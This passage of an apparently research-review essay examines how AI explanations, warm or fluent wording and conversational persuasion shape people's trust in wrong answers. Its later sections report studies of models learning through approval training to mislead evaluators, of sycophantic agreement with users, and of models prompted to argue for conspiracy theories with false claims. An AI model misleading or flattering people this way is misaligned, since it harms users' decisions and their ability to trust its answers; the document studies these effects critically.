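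The experiment also varied the help people had in judging the answer. One group had no way to check it, and another saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong. A third had to click a button that checked the answer against evidence before they could go on. A fourth could choose whether to click the button, and about half did. The icon alone made no difference, although with about 120 people per group the experiment could have missed a small effect. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button.

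People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The required button is a better test because the experiment assigned it at random. But every answer in the experiment was false, so even people who had become suspicious of everything would seem better at judging answers. An experiment would need to include true answers as well to show that a flat style or a verification button helps people tell true from false. The ratings also measure how much people trusted the answers, not whether they relied on them.

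### Warmth without a change of content

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied only the warmth of a chatbot's wording. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which year a country first recognised internet access as a human right. Each question appeared with the chatbot's answer already on the screen, and three of the six answers were right. People could question the chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

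The chatbot produced the warm answers by rewriting its neutral ones in a friendly tone with emojis. The researchers made each one open with "Amazing question!" and close with an offer to explore the topic further. The facts stayed the same, so differences in content can't explain any effect of these opening answers.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (p = .030). If half of people agreed with a neutral wrong answer, about two thirds would agree with a warm one. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result, but the estimated effect was almost the same when the chatbot was right. Warmth then made the odds of agreement about 1.9 times as high, though this narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Warmth therefore seems to have made the chatbot more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

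Even that is uncertain, since warmth had no significant effect on agreement (p = .077) or accuracy (p = .225) when the researchers analysed all the answers together. The analysis also adjusted for participants' trust in chatbots, which was measured only after the task. If warmth had raised that trust, the adjustment would have hidden part of its effect. The difference in perceived warmth between the versions also wasn't large. Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one 5.66.

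Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answer elsewhere. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking) from verification and reliance, and note that research often confuses the three. The distinction matters because, as Yazan's results show, a conversational style can make people more willing to accept an answer without making them less likely to check it.

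In real products, developers may train an assistant to be friendlier, and this training can also change the content of its answers. GeekWeek's *Miłe chatboty częściej się mylą i sieją dezinformację. Naukowcy ostrzegają* describes an Oxford study in which models trained to be warmer made 10% to 30% more errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, a tendency known as sycophancy.

### Fluency, tailoring and ideas about AI

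A text can be fluent without being warm, like a good encyclopedia article. Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers (*ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*).

Comparing a fluent but wrong chatbot with a curt but correct one changes fluency and correctness at the same time, so equal scores have two possible explanations. Suppose both chatbots score 6 out of 10. If a fluent and correct chatbot would score 8 and a curt and wrong one 4, then fluency makes up for the errors. If those two would also score 6, people didn't notice the errors and didn't care about fluency. Only the first explanation means that eloquence hides mistakes, and researchers need all four scores to tell which is right.

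Sundar believes tailoring matters because a reply that addresses the user's exact question seems made for that person. This is plausible, but his experiment with Liao combined remembered details, small talk and gradual typing, so any of the three could have produced the whole effect. Gradual typing might matter because it makes the assistant seem more like a person, or just because it slows the reader down.

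| Feature | Study | Did it vary on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Warm wording | Yazan and colleagues | Yes, as a set of compliments, emojis and friendly phrases |
| Fluency | Radboud University | No, correctness differed too in the comparison above |
| Tailoring | Liao and Sundar | No, part of the conversational version |
| Gradual typing | Liao and Sundar | No, part of the conversational version |

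People also have ideas about AI before a conversation starts. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people a short video that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, while a control group saw no video. In the first experiment, with 470 people, the companion video led viewers to attribute more mental capacities to LLMs, such as having intentions. In the second, with 604 people, the machine video made viewers less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

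People became more careful after a reminder that they were dealing with a machine, which seems to support Liao and Sundar. But the machine video didn't change what people believed about the mental capacities of LLMs, so their caution probably had another source. Only that video had a section on how LLMs generate text, which may have taught viewers why such a system can contradict itself.

### When checking is worth the effort

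Style can make an answer seem more likely to be right, but whether someone checks it also depends on how much work that takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) explain over-reliance as the result of weighing costs against benefits. On this account, a user checks an answer when the expected loss from an uncaught error is greater than the effort of checking. A simple version of the rule is to check if

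p × q × L > c

where p is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant whether her ticket is valid on a later train, and the assistant says yes. If the answer is wrong, she will have to buy a new ticket for $50. She thinks there is a 10% chance of a mistake. Reading the ticket conditions would reveal a mistake, if there is one, 80% of the time, but takes ten minutes, which she values at $3. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.80 × $50 = $4, which is more than $3, so she reads them.

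An explanation can change this calculation in two ways. If it quotes the relevant condition and gives its location, checking might take two minutes, or $0.60 of her time, and is worth doing if she puts the chance of a mistake above 1.5%. If the explanation is instead a smooth argument that tickets like hers are usually flexible, she may lower her estimate of that chance to 5%. The expected saving then falls to $2, less than the $3 cost of checking, and she gets on the later train without checking.

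The table assumes that the assistant is wrong 10% of the time in all three cases.

| | No explanation | Easy to check | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her estimate of the chance of a mistake | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of checking | $3.00 | $0.60 | $3.00 |
| Does she check? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average loss from mistakes | $1.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Average total cost, including effort | $4.00 | $1.60 | $5.00 |

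The convincing explanation costs her more than no explanation. Her lower estimate would be reasonable if the assistant made fewer mistakes when it could give such an argument, but here it doesn't. A single explanation can also have both effects. If the quoted condition looked so official that she put the chance of a mistake at 1%, the expected saving would be $0.40, and she wouldn't spend even two minutes checking. Something like this may have happened in Kim's experiment, where most participants never opened a source even though the links were on the screen.

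The rule also implies that people can act on wrong answers more often when an assistant becomes more accurate. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the possibility that people will stop fact-checking once AI is accurate often enough. Suppose the traveller's assistant improves until it is wrong only 5% of the time, and she knows this. Before the improvement, when the assistant gave no explanation, she checked every answer and caught 80% of the mistakes, so she acted on a wrong answer 2% of the time. Now checking isn't worth the effort, so she acts on a wrong answer 5% of the time. She is still better off, because her average total cost falls from $4.00 to $2.50. The same argument doesn't apply when a doctor saves time by not checking and the patient bears the loss from mistakes.

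### Checking in practice

In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, fifteen people judged whether a conversational agent's answers were correct, first without and then with search results. Search results roughly doubled the average time per answer, from 38.7 to 82.0 seconds. People recognised 77% of the right answers instead of 70%, but the average number of wrong answers they accepted also rose, from 1.00 to 1.47 (p = .052). People who looked further into the links tended to have lower false trust. A quick look at search results may therefore take time without revealing many errors, so q in the formula can be small.

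Yazan's participants had even less financial reason to check. They earned £12.50 an hour and at most £0.10 extra for a correct answer. If checking also took them an extra 43 seconds, that time was worth about £0.15, more than they could gain even if they were certain the chatbot was wrong. Yet 82 of the 199 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none.

Most people therefore seem to have followed a habit instead of deciding case by case. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to look elsewhere, and whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference. People did open ordinary web pages more often for questions they considered hard for the chatbot (p = .007), as the cost-benefit account predicts. But they rated the difficulty after answering, so what they found on those pages may have influenced their ratings.

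Participants who opened ordinary web pages were no more accurate than those who didn't, although those who consulted other AI tools were. Web search was at an unusual disadvantage in this experiment because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common but misleading search results. A traveller who checks a chatbot's answer against the official ticket conditions has a much better chance of finding a mistake.

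### Following wrong answers

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania use "cognitive surrender" to mean letting an AI's answer override one's own intuition and deliberation. They gave people reasoning and knowledge questions with optional access to ChatGPT, and secretly varied whether its answers were right. In one experiment with 359 people, participants followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, Futurism reports. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern.

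These rates cover only the questions for which people chose to use the chatbot, which may be the ones they were least sure about. Some people might also have made the same mistake without it, so the share who gave up a right answer of their own could be well below 79.8%.

Most reliance experiments make people choose an answer, but outside the laboratory they can often decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do so, in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong.

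In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments added payments for half the participants, who gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The table shows the results of the fourth experiment, in which every question came with a reminder of the payments. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

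| | No AI, no payments | No AI, payments | AI, no payments | AI, payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 32% | 87% | 76% |

Without payments, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. Wrong answers replaced "I don't know" responses for about 30 of those points and right answers for the other 17. Payments led people to consult the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and made them somewhat more willing to decline to answer. But under the payment rule, participants with access to AI still lost about 36 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for those without it. The results were much the same in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

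Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their confidence data point to the simpler possibility that the threshold stayed the same while people's confidence rose above it. In the third experiment, people who had access to AI and could win or lose money rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, although they got only 17% of the questions right. Answering makes money on average if the chance of being right is above 50%, so it was a reasonable choice for people who believed their chance was 73.5%. However, they rated their confidence after answering, so committing to an answer may itself have made them more confident.

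The researchers also argue that relying on the AI wasn't sensible delegation, because it was unreliable. But participants had little way of knowing that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. If assistants had usually answered their factual questions correctly, participants could reasonably expect the same here. The researchers found that several newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the six questions correctly. They acknowledge that "I don't know" responses might decline less with an AI that is usually right. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, according to IBM Think.

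Both sets of experiments concern AI answers in general, and neither establishes what explanations add. Marcoccia's group told the model to answer briefly and didn't compare answers with and without explanations. Kim's experiment made that comparison, but its participants chose between two answers, so it couldn't show whether explanations made them less likely to admit ignorance. Adding explanations to the film answers wouldn't reveal much about this either, because people with access to AI said "I don't know" for only 1% to 8% of the questions, and explanations could hardly lower that rate further. Such an experiment could mainly detect explanations that restore doubt, for example by contradicting themselves.

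## Explanations that persuade, through training or by intent

An explanation that contradicts itself gives users a reason to doubt the answer. Training that rewards a model for winning people's approval may therefore remove the contradictions without removing the mistakes, making the explanations more persuasive even though nobody intended it. Someone can also deliberately tell a model to convince people of something false. This difference in intent may matter for legal bans on manipulation.

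### Training on approval

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the assistant's outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. This training rewards answers that people are likely to approve, including wrong answers when people miss the errors.

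Suppose the first version of the assistant in the rare disease example answers "almost certainly" 20% of the time and "about 9%" the other 80%. Raters compare the two replies and prefer the wrong one 60% of the time because it reads more smoothly. In a standard idealised form of RLHF,

new odds of the wrong answer = old odds × (odds that raters prefer it)^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its first version. The old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the raters' odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. With β = 0.1, the new odds are 0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14.4, so the assistant now gives the wrong answer about 94% of the time. If raters had preferred the right answer 60% of the time, the same training would have reduced the mistake to less than 1%. A slight bias among raters can thus become nearly uniform behaviour in the model.

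Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model to win human approval makes it mislead real evaluators. One small model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote short programs. For the questions, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on judgments of similar arguments, and a general one, trained on people's preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward was for passing two simple tests, similar to the checks people had made in a pilot study. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

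| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Accepted wrong outputs | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models got hardly any more outputs right after training, but evaluators approved more of them. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. If about half of all the answers to the questions were right at both times, the first two rows also reveal what happened to right answers:

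change in acceptance of right answers = change in approval − change in error rate

This gives a rise of about 2 points with the general reward and a fall of about 10 with the task-specific one, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers.

Before training, arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject. One, for example, switched from defending option A to defending option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their invented evidence was more convincing, and their errors about cause and effect were harder to spot. The evaluators could consult the passage, but reading all of it would have taken about 15 minutes.

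But the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to under 500 during training. GPT-4o judged that at least 86% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage. Training could therefore hardly reward correct answers, and the model could raise its score mainly by making its arguments sound better.

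Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Something besides the shortened passages, perhaps the older model, must have contributed to the original result.

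The rerun doesn't settle whether approval training makes wrong answers more convincing, because the critics did not repeat the human evaluation. A model that gets 72% of answers right could still argue more convincingly than before for the 28% it gets wrong. The critics also reran only one of the three settings, although they found that the code had cut off roughly 30% of the programming problems as well. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they argue that Wen's figures are poor evidence of how large the effect is in normal training.

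*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, which trains a model on human approval, more than 80% of the model's replies got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the replies also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). These are measurements of the text, so they don't show how many people made worse decisions because of it.

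### Agreement with the user

People who rate replies tend to prefer ones that match their own beliefs, so training models on those ratings can make them sycophantic. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research in which models changed their position when users argued with them, and supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented. In one study, models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering.

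Suppose the assistant correctly tells the person with the positive test that their chance of having the disease is about 9%. The person objects that a 99% accurate test can't be wrong that often. A sycophantic assistant agrees, apologises and explains why the chance is really 99%. In the original version of the example, the assistant defended a wrong answer against a good objection. In both versions, the person gets a polite reply with reasons and ends up believing something false.

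Sycophancy also makes objecting a poor way to test an answer. Suppose an assistant gets 70 of 100 yes/no questions right, and a user objects to every answer and then accepts whatever the assistant says next. If the assistant changes 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, the user ends up with 80 right answers (24 corrected and 56 kept). If it changes 80% of both, the user ends up with 38 (24 corrected and 14 kept).

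The new explanation may omit that the user's opinion caused the change, just as the final answers in Young's tests often left out the planted hint. The user could therefore see their own opinion repeated with reasons that seem independent. To measure the harm, an experiment would have to let people object to both right and wrong answers and record what they finally accept.

### Deceptive explanations of headlines

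A model can also produce misleading reasons on request. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. Some people saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with a reason, and reasons for wrong verdicts changed beliefs more than reasons for right ones.

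The preprint reports 1,192 participants, but only 589 of them rated news headlines. The rest rated trivia. The version published at a 2025 conference, *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, seems to cover only the headlines. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes nearly 600 participants who judged true and fake news titles.

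Leaving out the trivia may have improved the study. One of the preprint's examples is the statement that the black box in a plane is black, which the researchers labelled true. The "deceptive" explanation was that black boxes are bright orange, which is correct. Anyone persuaded by it became better informed, but the analysis would have counted them as deceived.

Another weakness of comparing honest and deceptive reasons is that deceptive ones can change people's ratings more without being more convincing, if people start out leaning towards the truth. Someone who doubts a false headline might rate it 2 out of 5. An honest explanation can lower that rating by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one can raise it by up to 3. The comparison between wrong verdicts with and without reasons doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that explanations add to the harm.

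Deceptive reasons had less effect when they were logically invalid, such as when they were irrelevant to the headline. The researchers conclude that teaching people logic would help protect them. It might help against irrelevant reasons, but a valid argument can still start from a false premise. For example, it is valid to argue that a headline about a merger is true because the company has confirmed the merger, but a reader would have to find out whether the company had confirmed it.

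In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied explanations that an attacker has manipulated to make wrong answers credible. More than 200 participants reported almost the same trust in these explanations as in ordinary explanations of right answers. This comparison doesn't show how much the manipulation added, since people may trust ordinary explanations of wrong answers just as much. In Kim's experiment, people rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost identically, even though nobody had tried to make the explanations deceptive.

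### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

In a conversation, a model can also respond to doubts as they come up. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works as well for false claims as for true ones. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. In the first experiment, the average starting belief was about 55, so beliefs had similar room to rise or fall. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

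| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |
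| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |

Truth had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference, and arguments for the theory had a larger effect than arguments against it with two of the three newer models in the table. In the first experiment, people also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against them (3.84), and found the model less adversarial when it argued for their theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model was affirming something people already half believed, which would fit the research on sycophancy.

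In the first experiment, arguments against a theory produced large changes in belief more often than arguments for it, an advantage for the truth that the averages hide. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% changed their rating by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. After arguments for a theory, the share of people who said they would post something supporting it rose by less than 9 percentage points with any model, and none of these increases was clearly significant. This suggests that a change in belief doesn't always lead to a change in behaviour, although nobody actually posted anything.

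After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them and used a second AI conversation to correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This is encouraging, but every participant was corrected immediately, whereas people misled by an assistant at home usually won't be told.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6 without significantly weakening its arguments against the theories. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. Belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other conversations to produce the overall rise of 4.6. The paper attributes the improvement largely to these failures to promote the theories, but by these figures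 nearly half of it came from weaker persuasion in the conversations where GPT-4o did promote them.

The instruction didn't remove the effect because a model can mislead people with true facts. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations with this instruction, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points. For example, someone could list secrets a government really kept in the past to argue that it is hiding a disaster now. The conclusion wouldn't follow, even though each fact on the list was true.

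Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually resisted when told to promote a theory, even without an instruction to be accurate. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such requests, but the other models' results show that they don't always do so.

### How claims persuade, and their accuracy

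*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) investigated what makes such dialogues effective. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. A conversation with GPT-4o changed attitudes 41% more than a 200-word message it had written; for GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue, because conversations lasted nine minutes on average and people presumably read much more than 200 words.

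Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, changing attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Giving the model information about the user added only about 0.4 points, so tailoring may matter less than Sundar believes. However, every reply in a conversation is already tailored to what the user has written.

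When the models became more persuasive, they often became less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims, and 16.0% were inaccurate. A user in the most persuasive conditions therefore encountered an average of between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across all conditions.

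False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. This is a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

Volume also seems to explain much of AI's advantage over people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Relative to a neutral chat, ordinary people recruited online changed attitudes by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. The debaters had prepared for around eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Further coaching raised their effect to 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement.

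The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Because the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, the comparison doesn't show which mattered. But across 13 conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion (R² = 0.89) better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). This fits Marusich's finding that more persuasive wording didn't increase reliance when explanations were of similar length.

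People hardly noticed when the claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up". Users can't correct for false claims they don't notice, so accuracy depends mostly on the model and the people who build and instruct it.

The AI also changed behaviour. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence. These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In the political experiments, AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Even if a false belief fades later,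 a user who acts on it straight away is harmed.

### From persuading to explaining

The political experiments can't measure discrimination between right and wrong answers, because most policy questions have no agreed right answer. Costello's experiments come closer, since most of the theories were false, but rating a belief is different from acting on an answer. In both cases, the researchers chose a position in advance and told the model to persuade people of it. An assistant answering a user's question about a medical test has no such instruction and can change its answer during the conversation.

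The difference is smaller when a product gets an answer first and then asks a model to justify it, as Kim's and Palod's groups did. This is close to telling the model to argue for a position, which it can do whether or not the position is true. Asking it to assess whether the answer is correct would let it disagree, as GPT-4o sometimes did when Costello's group told it to use only accurate arguments.

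The effect sizes found in political persuasion probably don't apply to everyday factual questions. Political persuasion took long conversations with paid participants, while someone checking a train ticket may read one paragraph. In the 2025 political experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of attitude change, so three more claims would add only about 1 point. But people may accept a factual answer more readily than they change a political opinion. In Kim's experiment, a one-paragraph explanation raised acceptance of answers by about 8 points.

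People's difficulty noticing false claims is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in both the political dialogues and experiments with ordinary explanations. It is less certain that long explanations have the same effect as long political arguments. An experiment could test this by telling the same model to either explain or argue for a fixed set of answers, using different numbers of claims. If the number of claims matters in the same way, adding claims should raise acceptance of wrong answers as much as right ones under both instructions.

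## Safeguards in what the assistant says

People rarely notice false claims in an explanation, so researchers have looked for ways to make the assistant's mistakes easier to see by changing what it says. The simplest change is to tell the model to be accurate, but Costello's experiments showed that a model can follow that instruction and still mislead people with true facts. Other changes give the reader something to check or a reason to hesitate. They are useful if they reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones.

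The table shows the reply about the rare disease with each change applied. In every row except the last, the assistant still hasn't detected that its answer is wrong, which is when a safeguard matters most.

| Change | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | Almost certainly. The test is right 99% of the time, so there is only a 1% chance of a mistake. |
| Reasons for and against | Almost certainly. The test is right 99% of the time. On the other hand, only one person in a thousand has this disease, so some positive results come from healthy people. |
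| Evidence without a verdict | A positive result from a test that is right 99% of the time counts in favour of the disease. Its rarity, one person in a thousand, counts against it. |
| Quoted source | Almost certainly. The test's leaflet gives these figures: "Of 100,000 people tested, 99 with the disease and 999 without it had a positive result." |
| Stated uncertainty | Probably, but there is a 40% chance that I'm wrong. |
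| Contrast with the reader's likely view | Almost certainly. You may think a rare disease makes a false alarm likely, but rarity only matters before the test. |
| Correction of a conclusion that goes too far | The 99% figure is how often the test is right across everyone who takes it. It can't tell you how likely you are to be ill. For that, you need the share of positive results that come from ill people, which is about 9%. |

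A reader can see at a glance from the leaflet's figures that most positive results come from healthy people, though the assistant missed this. But the contrast makes the wrong answer more convincing.

### Evidence for and against

A two-sided explanation keeps the AI's answer and adds reasons against it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) goes further and proposes leaving out the answer. Miller compares two friends who help with decisions. Bluster always gives an opinion, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against that. Miller calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI.

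His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without choosing between them. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, can ask about it. The tool replies that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then ask the same about melanoma.

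Miller favours this design because, he argues, a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. He accepts that evaluative AI will probably take more effort to use than a recommendation, and intends it for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider.

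When he described the two friends to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. People may choose differently when they have work to finish. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

The best evidence for the idea comes from an experiment by Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*. Their 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, based on six facts such as its age and location. The researchers chose the houses so that a statistical model predicted six of the prices correctly and six incorrectly. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw evidence for and against all three prices. The table shows how often people's answers matched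 the prediction, rather than how often they followed it, because two of the groups never saw it. The discrimination row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched right predictions | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Matched wrong predictions | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Discrimination | 8.3 points | 4.5 points | 22.3 points |
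| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Showing people evidence on all three prices reduced how often they matched wrong answers by about 21 points, and right answers by about 7, compared with showing them a prediction. Both differences were significant, and people took no longer. Showing only the evidence for a hidden prediction worked badly, because people found it hard to interpret evidence without knowing what it supported.

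The 50% error rate favoured the format without a prediction. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had chosen the right price, showing the prediction would lead to more correct answers once the model was right more than about 76% of the time, assuming people behaved the same way. The group with evidence on all prices also had the best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how likely people thought their answer was to be right and whether it was. But their score of 0.27 was slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by rating every answer 50% likely to be right.

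Evidence can also mislead. In a follow-up where people explained their choices, the evidence about one house favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Everyone chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

A less obvious risk lies in how the system calculated the strength of each piece of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the option is right ÷ its probability if the option is wrong)

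For the positive disease test, this is log (0.99 ÷ 0.01), or about 4.6, which is strong evidence for the disease. But the starting odds of the disease are 1 to 999, whose logarithm is about −6.9. The sum is −2.3, which corresponds to a 9% chance. A system that lists only the weights leaves out the starting odds, so it repeats the assistant's mistake even though it gives no answer. Le's group avoided this problem by making the three price ranges equally common in their data.

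Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from a similar design. Participants saw 20 facts about each of four people and estimated how likely each was to earn more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The evaluative group got no recommendation but could click one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against. Access to this evidence did not significantly improve their estimates, and they made little use of it. Le's participants saw the evidence without having to click, which may explain the different result, but the tasks and incentives differed too. Miller had warned that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might also ignore evidence.

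Neither experiment involved conversation. The results were no more encouraging when language models wrote the arguments. In Palod's experiment, two-sided reasons seemed to make people more reluctant to accept any answer, and in He's loan experiment, the evaluative chat did no better than the plain chat.

Counter-arguments help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if they are more convincing when the answer is wrong. A model required to give an objection will give one even when its answer is correct, and a reader who sees one paragraph on each side may think a settled question is open. An objection can also be too weak. In the two-sided reply about the disease, the objection is that "some" positive results come from healthy people, which is true but omits that there are ten of these for every one from an ill person. A useful explanation has to show how much each reason counts, and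 a model that could do this reliably would often have got the answer right already.

### Sources and quoted evidence

A source lets the reader check a claim against something the model didn't write. Kim and colleagues found that sources on their own made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what a safeguard should do, but people usually didn't open the links.

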